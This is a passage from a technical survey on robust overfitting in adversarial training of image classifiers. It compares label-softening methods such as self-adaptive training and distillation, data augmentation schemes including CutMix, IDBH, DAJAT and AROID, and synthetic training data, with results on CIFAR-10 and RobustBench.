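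Dong, Liu and Shang ran a more direct test. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a WRN-28-5 normally on the fixed results. With ε = 16/255, the network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit on the original images, or on images with Gaussian noise of up to 80/255, a level they chose to make the test error comparable. This overfitting can therefore occur without an attack that adapts during training, and making the images harder is not enough to cause it. Wrong labels would explain both results, though adversarial changes also differ from noise in other ways.

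They also trained a WRN-28-5 for far longer than usual and found that its robust test error rose, then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In ordinary training, this pattern, called double descent, often appears only when many labels are wrong.

Some findings fit the explanation less well. Lee and Chung found that larger networks could learn many of the images that smaller ones couldn't, but a wrong label should be wrong for both. Each network faces its own attacks, though, so the two sets of attacked images differ. In the comparison by Stutz and colleagues, changing some training labels at random raised robust accuracy at the end of training, even though adding wrong labels should have lowered it. If the random labels change from one step to the next, they may help because the network can't memorize them and instead learns their average, which is a softer label.

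### How self-adaptive training updates the targets

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, began with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random. Partway through training, the network predicted the true class for about 80% of the training images, even though only about 60% of its labels were correct. Later it memorized the wrong labels and lost this advantage. Because the network's predictions were more accurate than its labels before then, Huang and colleagues used them to correct the labels.

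Their method keeps a target $t_i$ for each image, which is a probability for every class. It works as follows.

1. Set each target to the one-hot label, and train normally for the first $E_s$ epochs.
2. From then on, whenever an image comes up, compute the network's prediction $p_i$ and update the target:

$$t_i \leftarrow \alpha\, t_i + (1-\alpha)\, p_i .$$

3. Give the image a weight equal to its largest target entry, $w_i = \max_j t_{i,j}$.
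4. Compute the cross-entropy $H_i$ between each image's target and prediction, and update the network to reduce the weighted average:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i H_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j t_{i,j}\log p_{i,j} .$$

The default settings are $E_s$ = 60 and α = 0.9.

Suppose an image is labeled "cat", but the network keeps giving "cat" a probability of 0.3 and "dog" 0.7. After $k$ updates, the target for "cat" is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.9^k$. The last column below shows this target minus the prediction, which is how strongly the cross-entropy pushes up the "cat" logit before the image's weight is applied.

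| Updates | Target for "cat" | Target for "dog" | Image weight | Push toward "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.070 | 0.930 | 0.630 |
| 6 | 0.672 | 0.328 | 0.672 | 0.372 |
| 11 | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.220 |
| 12 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.198 |
| 30 | 0.330 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.030 |

At the 12th update, the target switches from favoring "cat" to favoring the new label. The image's weight falls until then, so an image with a doubtful label has less influence, and rises afterwards as the new label becomes more certain. The push toward "cat" shrinks by a tenth with each update, and by the 30th little is left to make the network memorize the old label. In real training the prediction would also change, since the network is still learning from the target.

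A fixed blend of 90% label and 10% prediction could never override a wrong label, because that label would always keep at least 90% of the target. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels random, a ResNet-34 trained with self-adaptive training reached 92.6% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 81.8% for early stopping. The running average was essential to this result, since accuracy fell to 72.0% without it but only to 92.5% without the image weights. The final targets gave the correct class for 94.6% of the training images.

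Accuracy also depends on when the updates start. Starting after 20 epochs instead of 60, when the network's predictions were still poor, reduced accuracy to 89.6%. Waiting for 100 epochs, which gave the network time to memorize wrong labels, reduced it to 88.8%.

A network that learns from its own predictions could also reinforce its own mistakes. In a longer paper, also titled *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021) analyze linear regression and prove that the gap between predictions and targets shrinks to zero if the learning rate η is small enough. Each step multiplies the gap by $\alpha(1-\eta d)$, where $d$ depends on the data and on the direction of the gap. With α = 0.9 and $\eta d$ = 0.5, for example, the gap falls by more than half at every step. But this guarantees only that predictions and targets end up agreeing, and they could agree on the wrong class.

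Very small networks are the known failure case. In an experiment on unattacked images with 15% of the labels random, self-adaptive training did worse than ordinary training on networks about ten times smaller than a standard ResNet-18. Such networks can't fit the training data, and their predictions are too poor to improve the labels. Adversarial training generally needs larger networks, so self-adaptive training might start to fail at a larger size when combined with it, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

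The method adds almost no computation, since training produces the predictions anyway. But it has to store the targets, which take up about 2 megabytes for CIFAR-10 and about 4.5 gigabytes for ImageNet.

### Adding self-adaptive training to TRADES

For adversarial training, Huang and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy term of TRADES and left the KL term unchanged. For a batch of $m$ images, the loss becomes

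$$-\frac{\sum_i w_i \sum_j t_{i,j}\log f_j(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i} + \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_i \max_{x_i'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(x_i')\big) .$$

The targets come from predictions on the unaltered images. They affect the attacked images only indirectly, through the KL term.

The network was a WRN-34-10, trained for 100 epochs with ε = 0.031 and β = 6 (written 1/λ = 6 in the paper). The learning rate dropped at epochs 75 and 90. With $E_s$ = 70, the updates began just before the first drop, when robust overfitting usually starts, and each target changed 30 times. The label in the example above would have switched to the other class in epoch 82.

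Under twenty-step PGD, the robust accuracy of TRADES peaked around epoch 75 and then declined. Self-adaptive training greatly reduced the decline and raised robust accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The 2021 paper reports gains in the same range under AutoAttack.

The lead on RobustBench is much smaller. In the copy saved on 2 April 2026, the two entries have the same architecture and ε.

| WRN-34-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
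|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Self-adaptive training with TRADES | 83.48% | 53.34% |

The difference in robust accuracy is 0.26 points, or 26 test images, which could easily be sampling error. Self-adaptive training also classifies 144 fewer clean images correctly.

The lead probably shrank partly because of the choice of checkpoint. Huang and colleagues' comparison follows both methods to the end of training, by which time TRADES has lost some of its robustness, while the published TRADES network came from an early checkpoint. Wu, Wang and Chen measured this loss on a ResNet-18, where TRADES fell from 50.1% to 48.2% under AutoAttack. A method that only prevented this drop would gain about 2 points at the last epoch and none at the peak. A stronger attack can't explain why the lead shrank, because Huang and colleagues found a lead of 1 to 3 points under AutoAttack too.

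But checkpoints may not explain everything. If self-adaptive training led by at least a point at every epoch, its best checkpoint would beat the best TRADES checkpoint from the same experiment by at least a point. Then either the TRADES network on the leaderboard must be better than the one Huang and colleagues trained for comparison, or their own entry must be worse than their best checkpoint. Alternatively, the lead may have been under a point at the peak, because the targets had changed only about five times by epoch 75 and the two methods had hardly diverged.

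TRADES already uses a soft target, because its KL term trains the network to match its own prediction on the clean image. This could be why TRADES overfits less than plain PGD training, and why replacing its remaining one-hot label helps less than it does in PGD training.

### Comparing softened targets on one network

Dong, Xu and colleagues tested self-adaptive training with plain PGD training instead of TRADES, on a ResNet-18 with ε = 8/255, alongside other methods that soften or filter labels. The "best" checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test set under ten-step PGD, which slightly inflates every method's reported accuracy.

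| Method | Clean, best | PGD, 10 steps, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 83.75% | 52.64% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Label smoothing | 82.68% | 53.70% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Co-teaching | 81.94% | 51.27% | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.81% | 53.81% | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Self-distillation with weight averaging | 84.84% | 54.89% | 50.42% | 49.83% |
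| Temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 55.79% | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Self-adaptive training raised peak accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points over plain PGD training. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen half a point from its peak with self-adaptive training and 5.9 points with plain PGD training. This result comes from a direct comparison and is much better than the one on RobustBench.

Label smoothing moves a fixed share of the probability from the correct class to all classes equally. It raised peak robust accuracy by 1.3 points, but robust accuracy still fell by 4.6 points afterwards. Softening every label in the same way therefore isn't enough to prevent overfitting, and the targets apparently have to reflect what each image looks like. Wu, Wang and Chen add that too much smoothing makes networks prone to gradient masking.

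Co-teaching trains two networks together and filters out images whose labels look wrong. It overfitted less than plain PGD training but did worse than the three methods below it in the table. Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute the worse results to the training data lost through filtering.

They present their own method, temporal ensembling, as the most robust. It leads self-adaptive training by 2.0 points under PGD but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack, and it is slightly behind at the last checkpoint. The AutoAttack results don't clearly separate the last three methods.

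### How the related methods work

**Temporal ensembling** keeps a running average $\hat p_i$ of the network's predictions for each image, as self-adaptive training does, but it never replaces the label. It adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

$$-\log f_{y_i}(x_i') + w\,\|f(x_i') - \hat p_i\|^2 ,$$

where the weight $w$ rises to 30 during training. The network can fit easy images with their one-hot labels early on. Later, the penalty stops it from becoming confident about an image that it was unsure of before. On SVHN, the method raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.6% to 51.4% at the best checkpoint and from 38.2% to 50.6% at the last.

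**Self-distillation** trains a network on softened labels from a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combine it with weight averaging. To soften the labels, they divide the teacher's logits by a temperature $T$ above 1, which makes its predictions less certain. Logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 at $T$ = 1, but 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10 at $T$ = 2. Averaging the $T$ = 2 probabilities with a one-hot label for the first class gives a target of 0.73, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.05. Chen and colleagues describe distillation as smoothing the network's outputs and weight averaging as smoothing its weights.

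Weight averaging and distillation seem to complement each other, since each still overfits when used alone. Rebuffi and colleagues found this for weight averaging. When Dong, Liu and Shang used distillation without averaging on a PreAct ResNet-18, with $T$ = 2 and an equal blend, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.8% at the best checkpoint to 46.3% at the last.

They then used their label-noise theory to choose better settings. They reasoned that the best targets are those closest to the true label distribution. They measured this closeness by the loss on attacked validation images, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are correct. Minimizing this loss gave $T$ = 1.47 and a target with 80% of its weight on the teacher's prediction.

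| PreAct ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 82.67% | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| Distillation, usual settings | 82.89% | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| Distillation, settings chosen for label accuracy | 84.26% | 49.05% | 48.80% |

With these settings the drop nearly disappeared, and it was just as small on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The peak changed by only 0.3 points, which suggests that better labels help a network keep its peak more than they raise it. These results are some of the best evidence for the label-noise explanation, because the researchers chose the settings to make the labels more accurate, and overfitting decreased.

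**Annealed self-distillation**, the method of Wu, Wang and Chen, needs no separately trained teacher. It uses a running average of the network's own weights, whose predictions $P_t$ are softened with a temperature that falls during training. The target is

$$\lambda_i P_t(x_i) + (1-\lambda_i)\, y_i ,$$

with $y_i$ the one-hot label. On CIFAR-10, the share λ given to the prediction grows from 0.7 to 0.95, as the averaged network becomes more reliable. If that network prefers a wrong class, its lead over the labeled class is subtracted from λ to give $\lambda_i$.

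This correction ensures that the labeled class always has the highest target. Suppose again that the image has the label "cat" and the softened prediction is 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". "Dog" leads by 0.4, so late in training $\lambda_i$ is 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55, and the target for "cat" is 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.615. Self-adaptive training would eventually relabel this image as a dog. Annealed self-distillation never replaces a correct label this way, but it also can't fix a wrong one.

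With plain PGD training on a ResNet-18, self-adaptive training raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.8% to 50.4% at the best checkpoint and from 43.2% to 47.2% at the last. The gains with TRADES were smaller, at 0.9 and 2.2 points, as one would expect if TRADES already softens its targets.

These comparisons favor the method because it averages its weights and the baseline doesn't, so a fairer baseline is weight averaging alone. When both sides used averaged weights for evaluation, softened labels added 0.9 points on the ResNet-18 (49.9% to 50.9%) but only 0.1 on a WRN-34-10 (54.0% to 54.1%). When both sides also used AWP, softened labels added a similarly small 0.25 points on the larger network. So on a large network, averaging the weights and keeping the original labels gives most of the method's benefit.

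**Guide networks** are small networks that help train larger ones, whereas usually a large teacher trains a small student. In *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the guide is a ResNet-18 that learns the true labels of clean images. A larger WRN-34-10 trains alongside it without using the labels directly, learning to give each attacked image the same logits that the guide gives the clean version.

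This part of the method comes from an earlier one called LBGAT. Liu and colleagues noticed that the larger network was more robust when the guide was somewhat less accurate on clean images. They therefore added a term that pulls the guide's outputs on clean images toward the larger network's outputs on attacked images, and that updates only the guide. The guide's clean accuracy fell and the larger network's robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose, but this worked only within a certain range of guide accuracy. The result fits the idea that overconfident targets are harmful, since a guide that fits clean images very well also tends to assign very high probabilities to its predictions.

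In the 2 April 2026 copy of RobustBench, LBGAT's WRN-34-10 has 52.86% robust accuracy, slightly less than the TRADES entry, and 88.22% clean accuracy, 3.3 points more. Low temperature distillation, another distillation method from 2021, has 56.94% robust and 85.21% clean accuracy with the same architecture. Its robust accuracy is 3.9 points higher than that of the TRADES entry, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the labels.

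## The view that training images vary too little: data augmentation

A network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs is trained on the same 50,000 photographs 200 times, so it can easily memorize them. Softer labels discourage memorization, while data augmentation alters or combines existing images to make new ones. If robust accuracy is low because the training images vary too little, augmentation should raise it without any new photographs.

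Rebuffi and colleagues tried augmenting images before and after the attack, and got significantly better results by augmenting first. Pasting over or erasing part of an image after the attack removes some of the adversarial change, so the network trains against a weaker attack.

### Cropping, cutout, mixup and CutMix

The standard augmentation on CIFAR-10 is random crop and flip. The crop adds a border of four pixels on every side, which makes the image 40 × 40, and then cuts a random 32 × 32 square out of it. There are 9 × 9 = 81 possible squares, and the flip, which may mirror the image, doubles this to 162 versions of each photograph. Even this modest variety matters a great deal. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with no augmentation at all, its robust accuracy was 42.3%, compared with 53.7% with random cropping. (They used a combination of attacks that gives almost the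 same scores as AutoAttack.)

Cutout covers a randomly placed square of the image with the dataset's average color and leaves the label alone. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$x = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)\,x_2, \qquad y = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)\,y_2 ,$$

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and splits the label between their classes in proportion to area. Suppose an 18-by-17-pixel patch from a photograph of a truck is pasted onto a photograph of a cat. The patch covers 306 of the 1,024 pixels, or 30%, so the new label is 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "truck". The cross-entropy becomes $-0.7\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log p_{\text{truck}}$. A network that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.61, while one that gives "cat" 95% and "truck" the remaining 5% has a loss of 0.93.

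Area is a crude guide to the right label, since the patch may show only the sky above the truck or hide the cat's face. *OA-CutMix* (2026) corrects the labels using outlines of the objects in each image. It also notes that researchers still routinely use plain CutMix and that it often outperforms more complex methods.

The first tests of data augmentation in adversarial training were discouraging. Rice and colleagues tried cutout and mixup at a range of strengths, but neither matched early stopping. Weaker settings didn't prevent robust overfitting, and stronger ones kept the network from learning enough. Two other papers from 2020, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* and *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, also found no benefit.

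### Adding weight averaging

With mixup, robust accuracy peaked lower than with random cropping but did not fall afterward. Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that weight averaging could take advantage of this.

They treat an averaged network as an ensemble, a group of networks that classify an image by averaging their predictions. If a network's output is roughly linear in its weights around the checkpoints, averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the predictions. An ensemble works best when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes. With random cropping, the checkpoints get worse after the learning rate drops, so the average includes increasingly weak members. An augmentation that prevents robust overfitting should keep all the members strong.

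Several experiments support this account. Three checkpoints from one CutMix run had nearly the same robust accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each misclassified an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly. Averaging over more checkpoints always helped with CutMix, whereas the best decay rate with random cropping was 0.9925, which covers only about 133 updates, or less than an epoch and a half. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points with cropping and by 3.8 points with CutMix, to 56.35%. A single CutMix network without averaging must therefore have scored about 52.5%.

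| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 42.3% | 49.7% | 7.5 |
| Random crop | 53.7% | 54.4% | 0.8 |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% | 5.0 |

Without averaging, CutMix was slightly worse than cropping, but with averaging it was three points better, as the hypothesis predicts. The first row is less consistent with the hypothesis, because a network that sees identical images in every epoch should overfit the most and gain the least from averaging, yet it gained the most.

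For their main result, they trained a WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs with the TRADES loss, CutMix and weight averaging. It reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without external data. The previous best method reached 57.14% when they retrained it, 2.93 points lower. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 87.25%. The table compares smaller networks, all with weight averaging.

| Network | Clean, crop | Clean, CutMix | Robust, crop | Robust, CutMix |
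|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.89% | 86.18% | 55.13% | 58.09% |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | 55.69% | 59.25% |

CutMix raised robust accuracy on every network but lowered clean accuracy on the two smallest, probably because they lacked the capacity to learn the harder images. On SVHN it gained only half a point. Photographs of house numbers often contain several digits, so pasting in part of another photograph can easily make the label misleading.

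### Why patches work better than blends

Mixup gained only about a point over random cropping, which Rebuffi and colleagues attributed to a trade-off between overfitting and underfitting. When λ is usually close to 0 or 1, the blends look much like one of the original photographs and the network still overfits, while more even blends look unlike any real photograph and lead to underfitting. The best setting kept the blends close to the originals. Cutout and CutMix, by contrast, worked best with large patches, 20 pixels on a side, which can cover 39% of the image.

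They suggest that mixup damages fine detail such as edges and textures across the whole image, while a patch leaves the detail on either side of its border intact. As further evidence, they separately tested each transformation in RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotation or extra contrast. Three were clearly harmful. The worst, inverting the colors, left robust accuracy five to seven points below that of the median transformation. Removing all three raised RandAugment's robust accuracy from 55.5% to 56.5%. However, inverting the colors keeps every edge in place, so that result is better evidence against drastic color changes than for the importance of edges.

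CutMix's advantage over cutout is easier to explain, because the network still overfitted with cutout but not with CutMix. CutMix also softens the labels, so variety may not account for the whole advantage. But mixup softens them too, and it gained far less.

### IDBH and the balance between variety and difficulty

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, argue that augmentation can beat early stopping without weight averaging, provided that the images are varied and not too hard. They measure hardness on a network that was adversarially trained without augmentation:

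$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}} .$$

If an augmentation lowers that network's robust accuracy from 50% to 40%, its hardness is 1.25. The measure is adapted from one in *Affinity and Diversity* (2020), which found that the best augmentations in ordinary training balance closeness to the original data against variety.

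Li and Spratling applied 12 transformations at different levels of hardness. Harder images generally reduced robust overfitting. Robust accuracy rose with hardness up to a point, beyond which the network could no longer fit the images and both clean and robust accuracy fell.

They then varied the diversity of the transformations while keeping their hardness fixed. One version of cutout kept the hole in the same place throughout training, while the other moved it to a new random place each time. Moving the hole greatly reduced robust overfitting and raised both clean and robust accuracy at nearly every hole size. Choosing at random from a larger pool of equally hard transformations also helped. These experiments are the most direct evidence that diversity matters, because the images did not get any harder.

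*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) found a similar pattern on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes. When RandAugment was limited to a single transformation, almost none of the transformations tested improved robustness, and three clearly lowered it. Yet including those three in the full pool improved the result.

Li and Spratling's own method, IDBH ("improved diversity and balanced hardness"), applies up to four changes in sequence: a flip, a crop, a change of color or shape, and the erasure of a random rectangle. The crop, a new one called Cropshift, removes a fixed total number of rows and columns and moves the remainder to a random position in the frame. With a total of 8, for instance, it might remove three columns on the left, one on the right and four rows at the top, leaving a 28 × 28 image to place. Li and Spratling used a search to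 choose the probability and strength of each change.

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreAct ResNet-18. AutoAugment applies combinations of transformations that an automated search found to work well in ordinary training.

| Augmentation | Best | Last | Best, with weight averaging | Last, with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and flip | 48.21% | 42.46% | 49.18% | 42.93% |
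| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% | 50.18% | 48.76% |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% | 50.57% | 47.50% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% | 49.53% | 49.59% |
| IDBH (strong version) | 50.74% | 49.99% | 51.49% | 50.77% |

Without weight averaging, IDBH's last checkpoint is 1.8 points above the best checkpoint for crop and flip, so augmentation alone beat early stopping. Cutout and CutMix also peak higher than crop and flip here, unlike in the early tests. Li and Spratling used a larger cutout patch than Rice and colleagues (20 pixels instead of 14) and a stronger attack for evaluation. Either could explain the difference.

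How hard the augmentation should be depends on the network. On the narrow WRN-34-1, the best cutout patch was only 8 pixels wide, and AutoAugment lowered peak robust accuracy by 2.5 points. On the wider WRN-34-10, IDBH raised the peak from 53.4% to 55.8%, but robust accuracy still fell by 1.8 points afterwards. Adding AWP raised the peak to 57.9% and almost eliminated the fall.

Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, suggests that random erasing is the key part of IDBH, but Liu's results support this only in part. Adding erasing to plain PGD training of a ResNet-18 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 41.1% to 45.5% at the last checkpoint but lowered it from 47.9% to 47.6% at the best checkpoint. With a squared-error loss, erasing also raised accuracy at the best checkpoint, by 1.3 points.

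"Augmentation alone" still includes the old methods, since IDBH uses flips and crops. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) tested five augmentation methods and found that newer ones improved robustness only when combined with classical changes such as flips and rotations, and reduced it when used by themselves.

### DAJAT and separate statistics for complex images

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, treat augmentation as a problem of moving between two kinds of data. The network trains on altered images but has to classify unaltered ones. Variety reduces overfitting to the training images, but the more they differ from the test images, the less of what the network learns carries over. An attack widens the difference, because it works on the pixel values that the augmentation has changed.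 When they trained a ResNet-18 on AutoAugment images alone, robust accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 50.0% for crop and flip. (These figures are for GAMA, an attack that gives scores close to AutoAttack's.)

Their method, DAJAT, trains on simple and complex versions of each image together. A training step runs as follows.

1. Make one simple version of the image with crop and flip, and two complex versions with AutoAugment followed by crop and flip.
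2. Attack each version separately. Two attack steps are enough for most of their experiments because ε starts small and grows during training.
3. Compute an AWP weight shift from the simple versions only.
4. At the shifted weights, average the TRADES losses of the three versions. Add a penalty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, that grows as the network's predictions for the three unattacked versions move apart.

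DAJAT also passes simple and complex images through separate batch normalization layers, which rescale each internal signal by its mean and standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and offset. The finished network uses only the layers for simple images. In a variant with three complex versions of each image, using the same layers for both types reduced robust accuracy from 51.8% to 43.6%.

After 200 epochs with a gradually increasing number of attack steps, a WRN-34-10 trained with DAJAT had 57.81% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 88.71% clean accuracy. TRADES with AWP and weight averaging had 56.17% and 85.36% after the same number of epochs. DAJAT also uses AWP and weight averaging, so its augmentation scheme accounts for at most 1.6 points of robust accuracy and 3.4 points of clean accuracy.

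It is uncertain how much of the robustness comes from variety, because the paper has two conflicting tests on a ResNet-18. In one, replacing a single AutoAugment version with a second crop-and-flip version lowered robust accuracy from 51.3% to 49.9%. In the other, robust accuracy was about the same with AutoAugment (51.2%) as without it (51.3%). Clean accuracy was higher with AutoAugment in both tests.

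### AROID and a policy for each image

IDBH uses the same augmentation policy for every image throughout training. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023) trains a second network alongside the classifier to choose augmentations for each image. This policy network assigns a probability to every available flip, crop, change of color or shape, and erasure. Training then samples one option of each type according to these probabilities.

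The policy network learns from a score with two parts. Vulnerability is the increase in the classifier's loss when an attacker alters the augmented image, and a higher value is better. Affinity is the increase in loss that the augmentation itself causes in a fixed network trained on unaugmented images. It counts against the choice, because a large increase means that the image has become unlike the original data. The score is

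$$\text{vulnerability} - \lambda \cdot \text{affinity},$$

with λ now a constant that sets how hard the images may become. Suppose an attack raises the loss on an augmented image from 0.6 to 1.5, and the augmentation raised the fixed network's loss from 0.2 to 0.5. With λ = 0.4, the score is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.78.

Gradients can't pass through operations such as cropping, so the policy network learns by trial and error. It draws up to eight augmentations for the same image and makes those that score above the average more likely. In the example, if the average were 0.70, the augmentation that scored 0.78 would become more likely. A further term keeps any probability from becoming very large or very small. Without it, the policy settled on a few choices, and the classifier's robust accuracy fell from 50.6% to about 22%.

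Added variety accounts for only part of AROID's gain in robust accuracy. On a PreAct ResNet-18, crop and flip gave 48.2%, choosing uniformly at random from AROID's augmentations gave 49.2%, and AROID itself gave 50.6%. AROID's policy search took about 9.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 413 hours for IDBH.

Li and colleagues also compared the methods on a WRN-34-10 with plain PGD training and no weight averaging or AWP.

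| Augmentation | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and flip | 85.8% | 55.5% | 52.3% | 46.6% |
| Cutout | 87.0% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 51.0% |
| CutMix | 86.9% | 60.1% | 53.4% | 49.8% |
| AutoAugment | 87.7% | 58.8% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| IDBH | 88.6% | 58.2% | 55.3% | 53.4% |
| AROID | 89.0% | 59.6% | 55.9% | 55.0% |

CutMix has the highest score under PGD but trails three of the other methods under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to gradient masking. CutMix also overfits by 3.5 points, although Rebuffi and colleagues saw no overfitting with it. AROID beats IDBH by only 0.6 points at the best checkpoint, and much of its appeal is that its search takes less compute.

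### What weight averaging and AWP add to the scores

The published results for a WRN-34-10 are hard to compare because some include weight averaging or AWP and others don't.

| Method | Weight averaging | AWP | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix (Rebuffi and colleagues) | Yes | No | 86.18% | 58.09% |
| IDBH | No | No | 88.61% | 55.83% |
| IDBH | Yes | Yes | 89.00% | 58.16% |
| DAJAT | Yes | Yes | 88.71% | 57.81% |
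| AROID | No | No | 88.99% | 55.91% |
| AROID | Yes | Yes | 88.39% | 57.03% |

The two methods without either technique score about 56%, and the rest score between 57% and just over 58%. DAJAT's lead of about two points over plain AROID therefore doesn't show that its augmentation is better. Even the order of IDBH and AROID depends on whether they use these techniques, though the rows come from different papers with different baselines.

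The gains from augmentation partly overlap with those from the other techniques. AROID raised robust accuracy by 3.7 points over crop and flip in plain PGD training, but by only 2.6 points when both methods were combined with AWP and 2.4 when both were combined with weight averaging.

These experiments also test the idea that augmentation is useful only with weight averaging. The table shows how many points CutMix gained over cropping in three papers.

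| Experiment | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | −1.1 | +3.1 |
| Li and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Li and Spratling, PreAct ResNet-18 | +1.5 | +1.4 |

Only the first experiment shows a large effect. The experiments use different networks, losses and training lengths, and CutMix seems unusually sensitive to such details. Addepalli and colleagues got 41.6% robust accuracy with CutMix on a ResNet-18, more than eight points lower than with crop and flip. So weight averaging and augmentation work well together, but augmentation doesn't always depend on weight averaging.

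### When synthetic images are plentiful

Augmented images tend to stay close to the photographs they came from. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 images made with mixup, cutout and CutMix and searched the CIFAR-10 training and test sets for the image most similar to each. The matches came mostly from the training set, while matches for additional real photographs were well spread over both sets. This suggests that new photographs cover parts of the test data that augmentation doesn't reach.

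The benefit of augmentation becomes less predictable when training includes 500,000 additional real images. CutMix lowered robust accuracy by 1.0 point on a WRN-28-10 but raised it by 0.7 points on a WRN-70-16. AROID still gained 3.5 points on a WRN-34-10.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested six augmentations on a WRN-28-10 trained with one million synthetic images from a diffusion model. They used the TRADES loss and weight averaging for all the networks.

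| Augmentation | AutoAttack | Change from crop and flip, in points | PGD, 40 steps | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and flip | 63.35% | – | 64.61% | 91.12% |
| Cutout | 63.30% | −0.05 | 64.54% | 91.25% |
| IDBH | 63.24% | −0.11 | 64.41% | 91.08% |
| RandAugment | 63.12% | −0.23 | 64.39% | 91.14% |
| AutoAugment | 62.86% | −0.49 | 64.07% | 91.23% |
| CutMix | 62.81% | −0.54 | 64.34% | 91.08% |

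No other augmentation beat crop and flip under either attack. Wang and colleagues trained the crop-and-flip network five times, and its accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Cutout and IDBH are therefore effectively tied with it, while CutMix and AutoAugment are probably a little worse. The test doesn't show that crop and flip is unnecessary, since every network had at least that much augmentation.

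The likely reason is that there was no robust overfitting left to prevent. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) lists augmentation among the remedies for robust overfitting, alongside methods such as AWP. The WRN-28-10 lost 9 points of robust accuracy after its peak when trained without synthetic images, and none when trained with a million. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for AROID's gain of only 0.17 points on a WRN-34-10 trained with 50 million synthetic images.

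CIFAR-10 may be a special case, because its images are small and generators imitate them well. On ImageNet, AROID raised the robust accuracy of a modern convolutional network from 36.2% to 40.4% at ε = 4/255, even though the dataset already has more than a million real photographs. Synthetic images may also be a poorer substitute on ImageNet. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which adding more than about 1.2 million synthetic ImageNet images made high-resolution classifiers worse, though more images kept helping at 64 × 64 pixels.

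## The view that data and computing power are the limit: synthetic images and scaling laws

Augmentation makes better use of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but 50,000 may be too few. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that a wide residual network could fit the whole training set under attack but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. They proved that robust classification can require far more examples than ordinary classification, even on very simple data.

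### Why robustness can take more examples

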